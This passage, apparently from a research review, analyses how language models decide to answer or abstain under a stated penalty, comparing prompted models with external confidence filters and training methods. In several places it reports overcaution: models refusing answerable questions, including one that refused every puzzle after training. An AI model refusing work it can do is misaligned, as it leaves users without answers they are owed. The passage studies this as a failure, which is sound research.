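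For policy B, the program ignores its cutoff and releases its highest-scored answers until it has answered as many questions as the model did. Policy C keeps the model's decisions but replaces its replies with its forced answers. The gap between the two methods is then

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D),

or 48 = 32 + 8 + 8. The sum is exact because B and C cancel.

A − B is the operating-point part of the gap, the effect of how many answers the filter lets through. Going from 40 answers to 80 adds 22 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Only 55% of the added answers are right, and breaking even with a penalty of 3 requires 75%, so they lower the score by 32 points.

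B − C is the part of the gap that comes from selection. Both policies release 80 forced answers, so they differ only in which questions they choose. The filter's 80 include two more right answers, each worth 4 points because it replaces a wrong one.

C − D is the drift part. The prompt with the scoring rule can change what the model answers as well as whether it answers. In the example, it turns two right answers into wrong ones, which lowers the score by another 8 points.

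Any part of the gap can be negative. If 58 of the model's 80 forced answers had been right instead of 54, the selection part would be −8 and the drift part 24. The gap would still be 48, even though the model would have chosen its questions better than the filter did.

The split changes the filter's coverage and not the model's, because a model that only answers or abstains doesn't rank its answers. If it answers 80 questions, nobody can tell which 40 answers it would have kept at half that coverage. Because only the filter's coverage changes, the selection part is always zero for a model that answers everything. The models that Wang and colleagues tested answered almost everything, and each gave its answer and its confidence in the same reply, so nearly all of their gap is the operating-point part. Zong and colleagues removed that part by setting equal coverage. The comparison by Terven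 and colleagues mixes all three parts.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a similar split for people who receive AI advice. They compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the advice equally often but picks the best occasions. The reliance loss is the points lost by following advice too often or too rarely, and the discrimination loss is the points lost by following it on the wrong occasions. The discrimination loss is never negative because nobody can beat the ideal decision-maker, whereas a model can beat a filter's ranking, which is fallible.

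Work on classifiers also compares selection with an ideal. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) defines ranking regret as the accuracy a classifier loses, at a given coverage, only because it picks the wrong examples to answer. Recalibration cannot reduce this loss if it keeps the scores in the same order, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that a method that reorders the scores can reduce it.

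The operating-point part of the gap does not show whether a model overestimates its chances or applies too low a cutoff. *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* (Goldsmith, 2011) describes a procedure that memory researchers use to separate these causes. People must answer every question, rate their confidence, and decide which answers to submit under a penalty for errors. Their ratings show whether they are overconfident, and their decisions show the confidence level above which they submit an answer. Among university students, the correlation between confidence and submitting an answer is often 0.95 or higher.

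Regression can also separate the causes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the study by Kumaran and colleagues that Moon cites, predicts a model's abstentions from the instructed threshold, the difficulty of the question and the confidence measured in an earlier phase. All three improved the prediction. But a 1-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold, so the model gave its confidence too little weight.

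### Coverage and selection in Moon's results

The rest of this section uses Terven and colleagues' scale unless otherwise noted. In Moon's main comparison, which included the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the filter scored 0.067 higher than telling the model the penalty, across twelve small model versions at a threshold of 0.5. The filter answered 46% of the questions, against 7% for the other method, and 71% of its answers were correct, against 82%.

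To measure selection, Moon counted how many questions each version had answered, then took that many answers, choosing those with the highest P(True). The table shows how many forced answers were right in each set, averaged over the twelve versions.

| Threshold | Questions answered, of 500 | Accuracy, model's choice | Accuracy, P(True)'s choice | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
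| 0.5 | 37 | 84.9% | 88.7% | 3.8 (−4.7 to 10.8) |
| 0.75 | 45 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 2.0 (−5.9 to 8.6) |
| 0.9 | 41 | 84.7% | 86.9% | 2.1 (−5.6 to 10.0) |

Both methods chose well compared with a random choice, which would have been right 47% of the time, and neither was clearly better. The selection part was −0.0002 points per question at a threshold of 0.5 (interval −0.004 to 0.003) and −0.002 at the other two thresholds. It was slightly negative because versions that answer more questions count for more in the score, and some of these chose better than P(True). At 0.75, an intermediate version of Tulu 3 answered 147 questions, and its choice was 9.5 percentage points more accurate than P(True)'s.

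Moon reports that scoring the models on forced answers changes their average score by at most 0.003. At a threshold of 0.5, the part of the gap due to the operating point must therefore be between 0.064 and 0.070, which is nearly all of it. The filter scored higher because it answered more questions. Roughly two thirds of the additional answers were right, and half would have been enough to break even at this threshold. At 0.75 and 0.9, the gaps of 0.004 and 0.006 are too small to split this way.

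The filter answered a further 39% of the questions, all of which the models declined. The test doesn't measure how well the models could have chosen among those questions, because a plain refusal doesn't show which of them a model would have answered next.

### Selection regret

With the original wording, most of Moon's models answered most questions, so Moon compared the answers they withheld. Selection regret is the number of right forced answers the model withholds, minus the number a confidence signal would withhold if it declined equally many questions, divided by the number of questions declined. In the made-up example, the model and the filter each decline 20 questions, and the model withholds two more right answers than the filter does, so the regret is 2/20, or 0.1.

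Against P(True), the average regret was 0.068 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.122). For every 100 answers withheld, the models withheld about seven more correct ones than P(True) would have. Moon also used a second signal, the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked, before answering, whether it knows the answer. Against this signal, the regret was −0.059 (−0.119 to 0.005), so the models' decisions were about as good as the signal or slightly better.

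Poor selection lowers the score by roughly the regret multiplied by the abstention rate. The released Tulu 3 had a regret of 0.087 against P(True), but it abstained on only 5% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, so poor selection accounts for about 0.004 points per question of its 0.140 gap. The three OLMo 3 versions had an average regret of about 0.10 and abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, so poor selection lowered their scores by about 0.05 to 0.07. The whole gap for the released OLMo 3 was 0.069, so selection matters much more for this family. These figures are approximate because Moon's regret pools several thresholds.

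The averages also conceal large differences between models. Regret against P(True) ranged from −0.290 to 0.188, and it changed with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts. Moon had planned two checks for such changes:

| Method | Regret against P(True) | Regret against the advance judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +0.068 | −0.059 |
| Only questions with an unchanged answer | +0.013 | +0.079 |
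| Released answers graded as the model gave them | +0.148 | +0.021 |

The check for unchanged answers is crude because it compares text, so a reworded answer counts as a change. At a threshold of 0.75, no reply from the released OLMo 3 was identical to its forced answer. Moon treats the regrets as an indication of how sensitive such measurements are, not as an established fact about the models. That seems right, since both checks reverse the sign of the second result.

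### Answers that change with the prompt

Answer drift nearly cancels out across the twelve small versions, but it can determine the result for a single model. The table below shows the split from Moon's scores for five models outside this group, at a threshold of 0.75 and with the "I abstain" line. The last column is the sum of the operating-point and selection parts.

| Model | Model's own replies | Same choice, forced answers | Filter | Gap | Drift part | Other two parts |
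|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.015 | +0.061 | +0.053 | 0.038 | 0.046 | −0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.026 | +0.042 | +0.060 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | −0.002 | +0.018 | +0.031 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +0.002 | +0.004 | +0.076 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.035 | +0.034 | +0.007 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.027 |

The filter beat Phi-4 by 0.038, but only because of drift. Phi-4 answered about 60% of the questions, and its replies were about 8 percentage points less accurate than its forced answers to the same questions. This may be because the added line allows only a bare answer, while the prompt for forced answers leaves room to work towards one. If Phi-4 had chosen the same questions but given its forced answers, it would have scored slightly higher than the filter.

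OLMo 3.1 32B shows the same reversal with the original wording. It scored −0.016 on its own replies and +0.027 on forced answers, compared with +0.007 for the filter. All these figures are single estimates on 500 questions, so the small differences could be due to chance.

An operator who uses the prompt loses points to drift, but this loss does not show that the model decided badly. The operator could avoid it by taking the decision from one prompt and the answer from another.

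### Which replies count as abstentions

A model's score also depends on what the grader accepts as an abstention. Moon's main grader is a language model that judges whether a reply attempts an answer. A simpler grader looks for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. With the original wording and a threshold of 0.75, both graders counted 12.7% of the replies as abstentions, and the language-model grader counted another 7.7% that had no such phrase in the first sentence. Nearly every abstention in the OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 versions also lacked one.

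The two graders disagreed on 207 of the released OLMo 3's 1,000 replies. The language-model grader counted 143 of these as abstentions, while the phrase search counted them as answers. About a quarter of those 143 had hit the length limit. The other 64 disagreements went the opposite way. Only 18% of the forced answers to the 143 questions were right, so counting those replies as attempts lowers the model's score substantially. When all attempts were scored on forced answers, the model averaged −0.068 under the language-model grader and −0.136 under the phrase search. This difference is as large as the gap between the model and the filter.

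The choice of grader also affected selection regret. Only four of the twelve versions had enough declared abstentions for the phrase-based grader. For these four, using that grader raised the regret against P(True) from 0.097 to 0.296 and the regret against the advance judgement from 0.002 to 0.172. Part of the increase may come from its stricter marking, since it accepts only listed names as correct.

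In Moon's audit, the language model was a more accurate grader than the phrase-based one. On 240 randomly chosen replies, it agreed with the final human-checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the phrase-based grader. On 60 replies where the two disagreed, the language model was right 86.7% of the time and the phrase-based grader 10%. When the prompt fixed the wording of an abstention with the "I abstain" line, the graders disagreed about abstention on at most 1% of any version's replies.

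### The filter's additional information

Even with an exact split, the comparison is unfair because a recalibrated filter uses information that the prompted model lacks. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can attribute poor results to a biased decision-maker only if the experiment provided the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed decision-making, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their conditions.

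The labelled answers used for recalibration show how often the model succeeds on questions of this kind. In Moon's test, 47% of the forced answers were right. Even a program with a worthless confidence score could use this rate to decline every question at a threshold of 0.5, and so avoid large losses. The prompted model is not given its success rate. Without its labels, Moon's filter would have done worse than the cautious prompt at a threshold of 0.75.

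Models can use such information when they receive it, though unevenly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them, which meant that accepting all nine would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

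Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts as it gained experience, reaching about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. Its ability to tell feasible contracts from infeasible ones did not improve. It had some of this ability from the start, but could earn money from it only once it began to decline contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to earn about nothing. Experience improved Claude's operating point but not its selection, which is also what recalibration does for a filter.

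A record of past results seems to help less than recalibration. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had four models answer 50 questions about common misconceptions and state their confidence, then put the scored record in the prompt for other tests. The record alone reduced the average calibration error, the difference between confidence and accuracy, from 0.311 to 0.279. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced it more, to 0.166, and adding the record reduced it further, to 0.130. Because the record came from different questions, it could reveal a general tendency to overconfidence but not the success rate on the test.

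The filter also has the advantage of a second look, because P(True) judges a finished answer in a new conversation, while the prompted model has to decide in the same reply in which it answers. Moon's results for the released OLMo 3 allow an estimate of how much the second look helps. Two filters used the same forced answers and the same 2,540 labels, but one relied on P(True) and the other on the model's advance judgement. On the error-penalty scale, the P(True) filter scored higher by 0.048 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.046 at 0.6 and 0.019 at 0.75. These differences are roughly half of its total lead over always abstaining.

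Having a model reassess its answer does not always help. For all three OLMo 2 versions and one version of Tulu 3, the advance judgement ranked right answers above wrong ones better than P(True) did.

### A fairer test

None of the three direct comparisons gives the prompted model both the labelled results and a second look. A test that did so could work as follows:

1. Collect a forced answer to every question. In a new conversation, show the model the question and its answer and let it decide whether to release the answer. Both methods then judge the same finished answers, and the drift part is zero.
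2. Add graded examples of the model's earlier answers to the prompt, taken from the same set that the filter uses for recalibration.
3. State the threshold and allow exactly two replies, so that no grader has to guess what counts as an abstention.
4. Repeat the test at several thresholds and calculate the operating-point and selection parts for each.

The prompt in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) can serve as a template for the second step. It lists questions a model has answered, the model's responses and whether each was right, and ends with a request for the probability that a new response is correct. The fairer test would end with a request for a decision instead.

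Experimenters could also remove the labels, the second look or both, and limit the filter in the same way. A filter without labels would use raw scores, and one without a second look would use the advance judgement. Comparing each version of the prompt with the matching filter would show how much of the gap comes from each kind of information.

Both methods should receive the same number of labels. Thousands of labeled examples would make the prompt very long, but Moon's filter for OLMo 3 needed only 200 to beat always abstaining. The labels should also be used to choose the prompt, since adding one line to it can change a model's coverage more than any change in the threshold.

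The form of the information in the prompt also matters. If the prompt contains only raw examples, a model may fail because it does not work out its success rate from them. If the prompt gives the success rate for each range of P(True), along with the score of the current answer, the model only has to look up a number and compare it with the threshold. Hullman and colleagues distinguish between failing to extract the relevant information and failing to choose the best action based on the information extracted. Running the test with both forms would show which error a model makes.

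## Training a model to follow a stated threshold

The models discussed so far received the scoring rule only in the prompt, after training. Further training might teach a model to apply the rule itself, so the operator would not need an outside program. Researchers have tried both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, they work out which questions the model should answer at each threshold and train it to copy those decisions. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several replies to each question, and training makes replies that score higher under the rule more likely.

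Scores in this section use the error-penalty scale, except in the account of Terven and colleagues' experiment.

### Copying a filter's decisions

Moon trained the released OLMo 3 7B with supervised learning, using an external threshold to set the training targets. The model first had to answer 2,276 TriviaQA questions without abstaining, and Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right from recalibrated P(True). For prompts that stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the target was the model's own answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. For prompts with no rule, or with an instruction never to abstain, the target was always the model's answer. Moon trained three versions this way with different random seeds. A later version, trained with one seed, used thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

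The table shows coverage on 1,000 test questions. An asterisk marks thresholds that were absent from that version's training.

| Threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four | External filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17%* | 64% | 68% |
| 0.4 | not tested | 54%* | 47% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4%* | 19%* | 27% |
| 0.7 | not tested | 7% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 1%* | 5%* | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

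The versions trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at the stricter 0.5, although the rule requires the opposite. At 0.75, training raised the score from −0.234 to +0.004, which closed most of the gap to the filter's +0.036. It did so only because the models now declined 99% of the questions, withholding about 95% of the correct answers whose estimated chance of being right was above 0.75. Moon suspects that two training values were too few, especially since the target at 0.9 was to abstain on 97% of the questions.

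At a threshold of 0.5, these versions answered almost as many questions as the P(True) filter but earned only about 60% of its score, because they were worse at choosing which questions to answer. A filter that used the model's judgement, before answering, of whether it knew the answer did barely better. The P(True) filter's advantage therefore seems to come from judging the answer after it is written.

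Training at four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell almost steadily as the threshold rose, and decisions reversed on only 0.1% of the questions, compared with 14.6% for the other versions. The model also scored above zero at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed before the run. One part required the model's decisions at each unseen threshold to agree better with the filter at that threshold than with the filter at either neighbouring trained value, and they did so at none of the four. This requirement is demanding, because a model that followed the threshold consistently but a little too cautiously would also fail it. At 0.6 the model answered 19% of the questions, about as many as the filter did at 0.7. The fourth version also trained on 50% more examples, so the improvement may not be due to the additional thresholds alone.

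A change of wording weakened the effect of training more. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, coverage at 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94% in the versions trained at two thresholds and from 6% to 93% in the other. The untrained model answers 97% of questions when given this line, so adding it removed nearly all the caution that training had added. The versions trained at two thresholds had also learned to respond to a particular sentence more than to the rule it expressed, and they failed to apply the rule when prompts gave a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points instead of a threshold. They answered between 32% and 42% of these questions, and no fewer as the penalty rose.

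Moon also tested whether the training had taught OLMo to judge its own knowledge. In a control, OLMo was trained on the same prompts, with the same number of answers at each threshold, but estimates from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, determined which questions to answer. If OLMo had learned to judge its own knowledge, its own labels should have led to a better choice of questions than Qwen's, but there was no detectable difference. A policy that used the average accuracy of other models on each question chose about as well. Moon concludes that OLMo had learned which questions are generally difficult.

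Qwen2.5-7B did better. After training at the same two thresholds, it scored +0.088 at the unseen 0.75, up from −0.054, and its own labels worked better than OLMo's. An external threshold scored about +0.10 for this model in Moon's main comparison, so training closed most of the gap. The training data may explain part of the difference from OLMo. At a threshold of 0.9, 29% of Qwen's training questions had an answer as the target, against 3% of OLMo's, so Qwen saw many examples of both answering and abstaining. The result comes from one seed and 500 questions.

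### How the stated cost drops out of the reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher to decide which questions the model should answer, but the model can learn about the penalty for errors only by trying different replies. Training usually compares each reply with others to the same question. Terven and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other replies from each reply's reward. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the reply becomes more or less likely.

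Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that on their scale every answer earns c − t. If all the replies in the group are answers, the advantage of one of them is

(c − t) − (average c of the others − t) = c − average c of the others.

The threshold has cancelled out. The table shows the calculation for two groups of four replies. The first group has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the second is the same except that an abstention replaces one of the wrong answers.

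| Reply | No abstention, t = 0.6 | No abstention, t = 0.9 | One abstention, t = 0.6 | One abstention, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| Wrong answer | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.63 |
| Abstention | none | none | +0.27 | +0.57 |

A higher threshold makes abstaining more attractive only if the group includes an abstention; otherwise, the training signal is identical at both thresholds. A model that starts out answering nearly everything will seldom produce a group with an abstention, so it gets little information about the penalty it is supposed to learn. On the error-penalty scale, the penalty would still multiply all the advantages in a group without abstentions by 1 + λ, but the larger training steps would only favour right answers over wrong ones.

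Terven and colleagues trained four variants of Qwen3-14B, each with three seeds, on 504 TriviaQA questions. The prompts stated thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 in training, and 0.65 and 0.85 in the test. Each question appeared three times, with eight replies sampled each time. The scores below are on Terven and colleagues' scale.

| Variant | Replies compared | Thresholds per question | Cost in the reward | Score | Coverage | Selective risk |
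|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | One | Stated threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| B | 8 | One | Stated threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% |
| C | 8 | All three | Stated threshold | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| D | 8 | All three | Always 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |

All four variants improved greatly on the untrained model, which scored −0.141 with the same kind of prompt. None reached the recalibrated filter's +0.024, and all four scored below zero on NQ-Open. The differences between the variants are inconclusive. Even the largest, 0.036 between C and D, has a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084, and its sign reversed in one of the three seeds.

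Variant D is a useful control because its prompts stated different thresholds while its reward always used the same penalty. If varying the penalty had taught the model to apply the threshold, raising the threshold should have lowered coverage more in C than in D. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in C and 2.2 in D, while the filter's coverage fell from 40% to 0.1%. Training had made the models more cautious at every threshold. Terven and colleagues note that the penalty cancelling out could be one obstacle, but their experiment does not show that it caused these results.

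In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a different group, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), found the same insensitivity in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts that each stated a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. In preliminary tests on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the refusal rate barely changed with the threshold. The model refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

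Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training, but their training method may also have contributed. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which takes a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a group has only two different rewards, this division makes the advantages the same whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty's size can therefore matter only when a group contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

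### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got better results by training a separate model for each penalty. They used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model's prompt states its penalty, but the number never changes, so the model has to learn only one level of caution.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to state a confidence with each answer, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. For each penalty, a program then withheld answers whose confidence was below the corresponding threshold. The last column shows how much higher the specialist scored.

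| Penalty | Threshold | Filter, right | Filter, wrong | Specialist, right | Specialist, wrong | Specialist's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.003 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | +0.015 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | +0.044 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | +0.040 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | +0.186 |

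At a penalty of 10, the specialist answered 20% more of the problems correctly than the filter did, with almost no additional errors. Some of this lead comes from a badly placed cutoff. The filter's results are almost identical at cutoffs of 0.67 and 0.83, so the model rarely stated a confidence between those values, but raising the cutoff to 0.91 halves coverage. Mohamadi and colleagues did not recalibrate the confidence. By their published rates, keeping the cutoff at 0.83 would have raised the filter's score at a penalty of 10 from about 0.17 to 0.23, removing a third of the specialist's lead in score.

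The specialist would still be ahead by about 0.12. It may have chosen its problems better or solved more of them, since the two models were trained differently. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a specialist can devote its capacity to one decision, while the other model must learn accurate confidence over the whole range. They selected the checkpoints on the same 2,538 problems used for these results, and say that a separate test set would be cleaner.

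The specialists decline the harder problems. The one trained with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained on 154 problems, and the model trained without a penalty solved only 34% of these, compared with 88% of all problems. The skill also carried over to new questions in a medical test with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Specialists trained on short exam questions from MedMCQA with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 all scored above zero on the longer clinical cases of MedQA. With a penalty of 5, the model answered 5.6% of the MedQA questions, and 86% of those answers were right, more than the 83% needed to break even.

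A specialist beats an external threshold, but it has seen only one penalty, so it has not learned to follow a stated threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with penalties drawn at random from the same five values and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the specialists. If a model ignores the stated number, these random penalties have the same average effect as a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. An operator who wants the specialists' advantage therefore needs another model whenever the penalty changes substantially.

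### Collapse into constant abstention

High penalties can also teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up refusing every puzzle and scored zero. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 under the penalty of 20, so refusing everything was far from the best policy. The model trained with a penalty of 10 also refused 97% of the easy puzzles for a time, before the rate fell back to 10%.

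Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain mathematically how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a, and an answer has an expected score of m. Since abstaining scores 0, the model's expected score is a × m. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, and the slope of the expected score with respect to the log-odds is

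a(1 − a) × m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and about 0.01 at a = 0.01, so a model learns more slowly as it abstains more often, even on questions where answering would raise its expected score.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward as it moves away from its original behaviour and should pull it back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor a(1 − a) as the reward signal, so both fade together. The KL penalty for always abstaining is also small. For a model that originally answered with probability 0.88, it is about 2.1 times the penalty's weight, or 0.11 points at a weight of 0.05, which is at the upper end of the typical range.

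The collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, abstaining must be a reply the model can choose, and the decisions on different questions must share parameters through a signal with a limited range. Because the parameters are shared, training the model to abstain on hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. If each question had its own parameter, the decisions would settle close to the correct rule. During a collapse, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve seems to show progress while coverage falls towards zero. The model can recover in theory, but only after a very long time.

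The first condition may help explain why the MATH specialists kept answering. The model trained without a penalty solves 88% of those problems, so answering everything gains points at penalties up to 5 and loses points only at 10.

Che and colleagues also show that GRPO can change the threshold a model learns. Take a group of G replies with one answer and G − 1 abstentions. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. With eight replies that is plus or minus 2.65, whatever the stated penalty. Training then proceeds as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 0.5. With a stated penalty of 4.5, the correct threshold is 0.82, but the model would learn to answer questions on which its chance of being right is only 60%. Neither Terven and colleagues nor Mohamadi and colleagues used a method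 with this division, so it does not explain their results.

In Che and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, within ten training steps the penalty had stopped the model from answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also showed the late recovery that the theory predicts. The proofs cover simplified models and do not extend to an ordinary transformer, which uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer.

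### Training the confidence and leaving the threshold outside

As a remedy, Che and colleagues take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward depends on both the answer and the accuracy of the reported confidence. A program applies the threshold later. Because every reply includes a confidence, the training signal for improving it does not fade. In their experiments, this method raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

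Wu and colleagues had reached a similar design after stating thresholds in the prompt failed. Like the Behavioral Alignment Score, their reward averages over all thresholds and favours honest reports of confidence. A right answer with confidence s earns 2s − s², and a wrong one loses s². They measured how much withholding low-confidence answers improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the improvement on a logarithmic scale was 0.806 for their 4-billion-parameter model and 0.207 for GPT-5.

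Both groups thus train the model's confidence but still apply an external threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues' specialists outscored that arrangement at every penalty above zero. Confidence training can also fail on its own. When Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to state its recalibrated chance of being right, two of the three versions gave 29% for about 99% of their answers, and applying an external threshold of 0.75 to one version's confidence scored exactly zero. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence varied more after the same training, and a threshold of 0.75 scored +0.074, slightly less than the +0.088 Qwen scored when Moon trained the decision directly.

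## What a gap does and does not show about a model's own credences

When an external threshold outscores a prompted model, the gap may show that the model has credences about its answers but does not use them. That depends partly on what a credence is. Many accounts go back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who tied degrees of belief to choices made when something is at stake.

### Belief as a basis of action

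In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey considers two ways to define how strongly a person believes something. The first is the intensity of a feeling of conviction. Ramsey rejects this because people often feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, and instead adopts the second, which is how far the person is prepared to act on the belief. A person can hold a belief without acting on it now, as long as it would guide their actions in suitable circumstances. Similarly, arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would kill anyone who did.

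Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right. The traveller takes it but could also cross the fields to ask someone the way. The surer the traveller is, the shorter the detour worth making. If r is the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of the longest detour the traveller would accept, the degree of belief is

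p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

If the right destination is worth 10 points more than the wrong one and the traveller would give up at most 2 points to make a detour, p is 0.8.

The answering rule is a special case of Ramsey's formula. A right answer earns 1 point more than abstaining and 1 + λ points more than a wrong answer, so the formula gives 1 − 1/(1 + λ), which equals the threshold λ/(1 + λ).

Bradley points out in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that the method presupposes that people choose what has the best expected consequences. Ramsey thought this theory was false in detail but useful, like Newtonian mechanics. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript written in 1929, he gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

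If a degree of belief is a readiness to act, a score that never affects what a model would do is not the model's degree of belief. It is then close to a contradiction to say that a model has a credence it never uses, though a credence could still guide its choices in some circumstances and not in others. For instance, a credence might guide the model when a separate call asks for the decision, but not when the model must answer and decide in one reply. The claim that a model never uses its credence at all requires a view on which a credence is more than a pattern in the model's choices.

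### Standards for attributing credences to language models

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of credences. Behaviourists treat them as a convenient description of an agent's choices, derived from those choices. Mentalists hold that they are real mental states that, together with the agent's values, cause the choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally and in the mentalist sense. They think language models plausibly have such states but find the evidence inconclusive.

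They also doubt that the usual methods would measure these states. A stated confidence is one of several numbers the model might have produced for the same prompt. The agreement between repeated answers depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Output probabilities apply to tokens, not to propositions. External filters use all three as confidence scores. A filter can work well even if its score is not a credence, but inferring unused credences from a gap works only if the score is one.

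Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. Bets are a poor guide, they argue, because a model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about them. Researchers can, however, read and alter its internal activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

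- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits together logically and does not change when a sentence is rephrased.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that classified statements about common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe that works well as a filter on one set of questions may therefore be detecting something other than a belief.

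Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the recommendation depended on that representation. To test abstention in the same way, researchers would shift the model's representation of "my answer is right" towards falsehood and check whether it abstains more often.

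Some critics deny that language models can have beliefs, because they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training goal does not determine how the system achieves it, and that tracking the truth could help a model predict text. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) also criticize arguments meant to debunk the attribution of mental states to language models.

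### From a gap to unused credences

The inference from a gap has five steps:

1. A program obtains a confidence score from the model and applies the threshold to it.
2. The program's decisions earn more points than the model's own.
3. The model's credences would therefore have supported better decisions.
4. A model that used its credences would have made those better decisions.
5. The model therefore does not use its credences.

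An experiment can establish the first two steps. The third requires assuming that the score measures the model's credence and contains no information from elsewhere. The fourth requires assuming that a model using its credences would also compare them with the stated threshold t and value the points as the prompt describes. The third and fourth steps also require assuming that the model has a stable credence.

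The table shows what to expect if credences play no part in the decision, and under each of five rival explanations. Each row applies only if nothing else is wrong.

| Explanation | Coverage as t rises | Selection at matched coverage | When the prompt supplies the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
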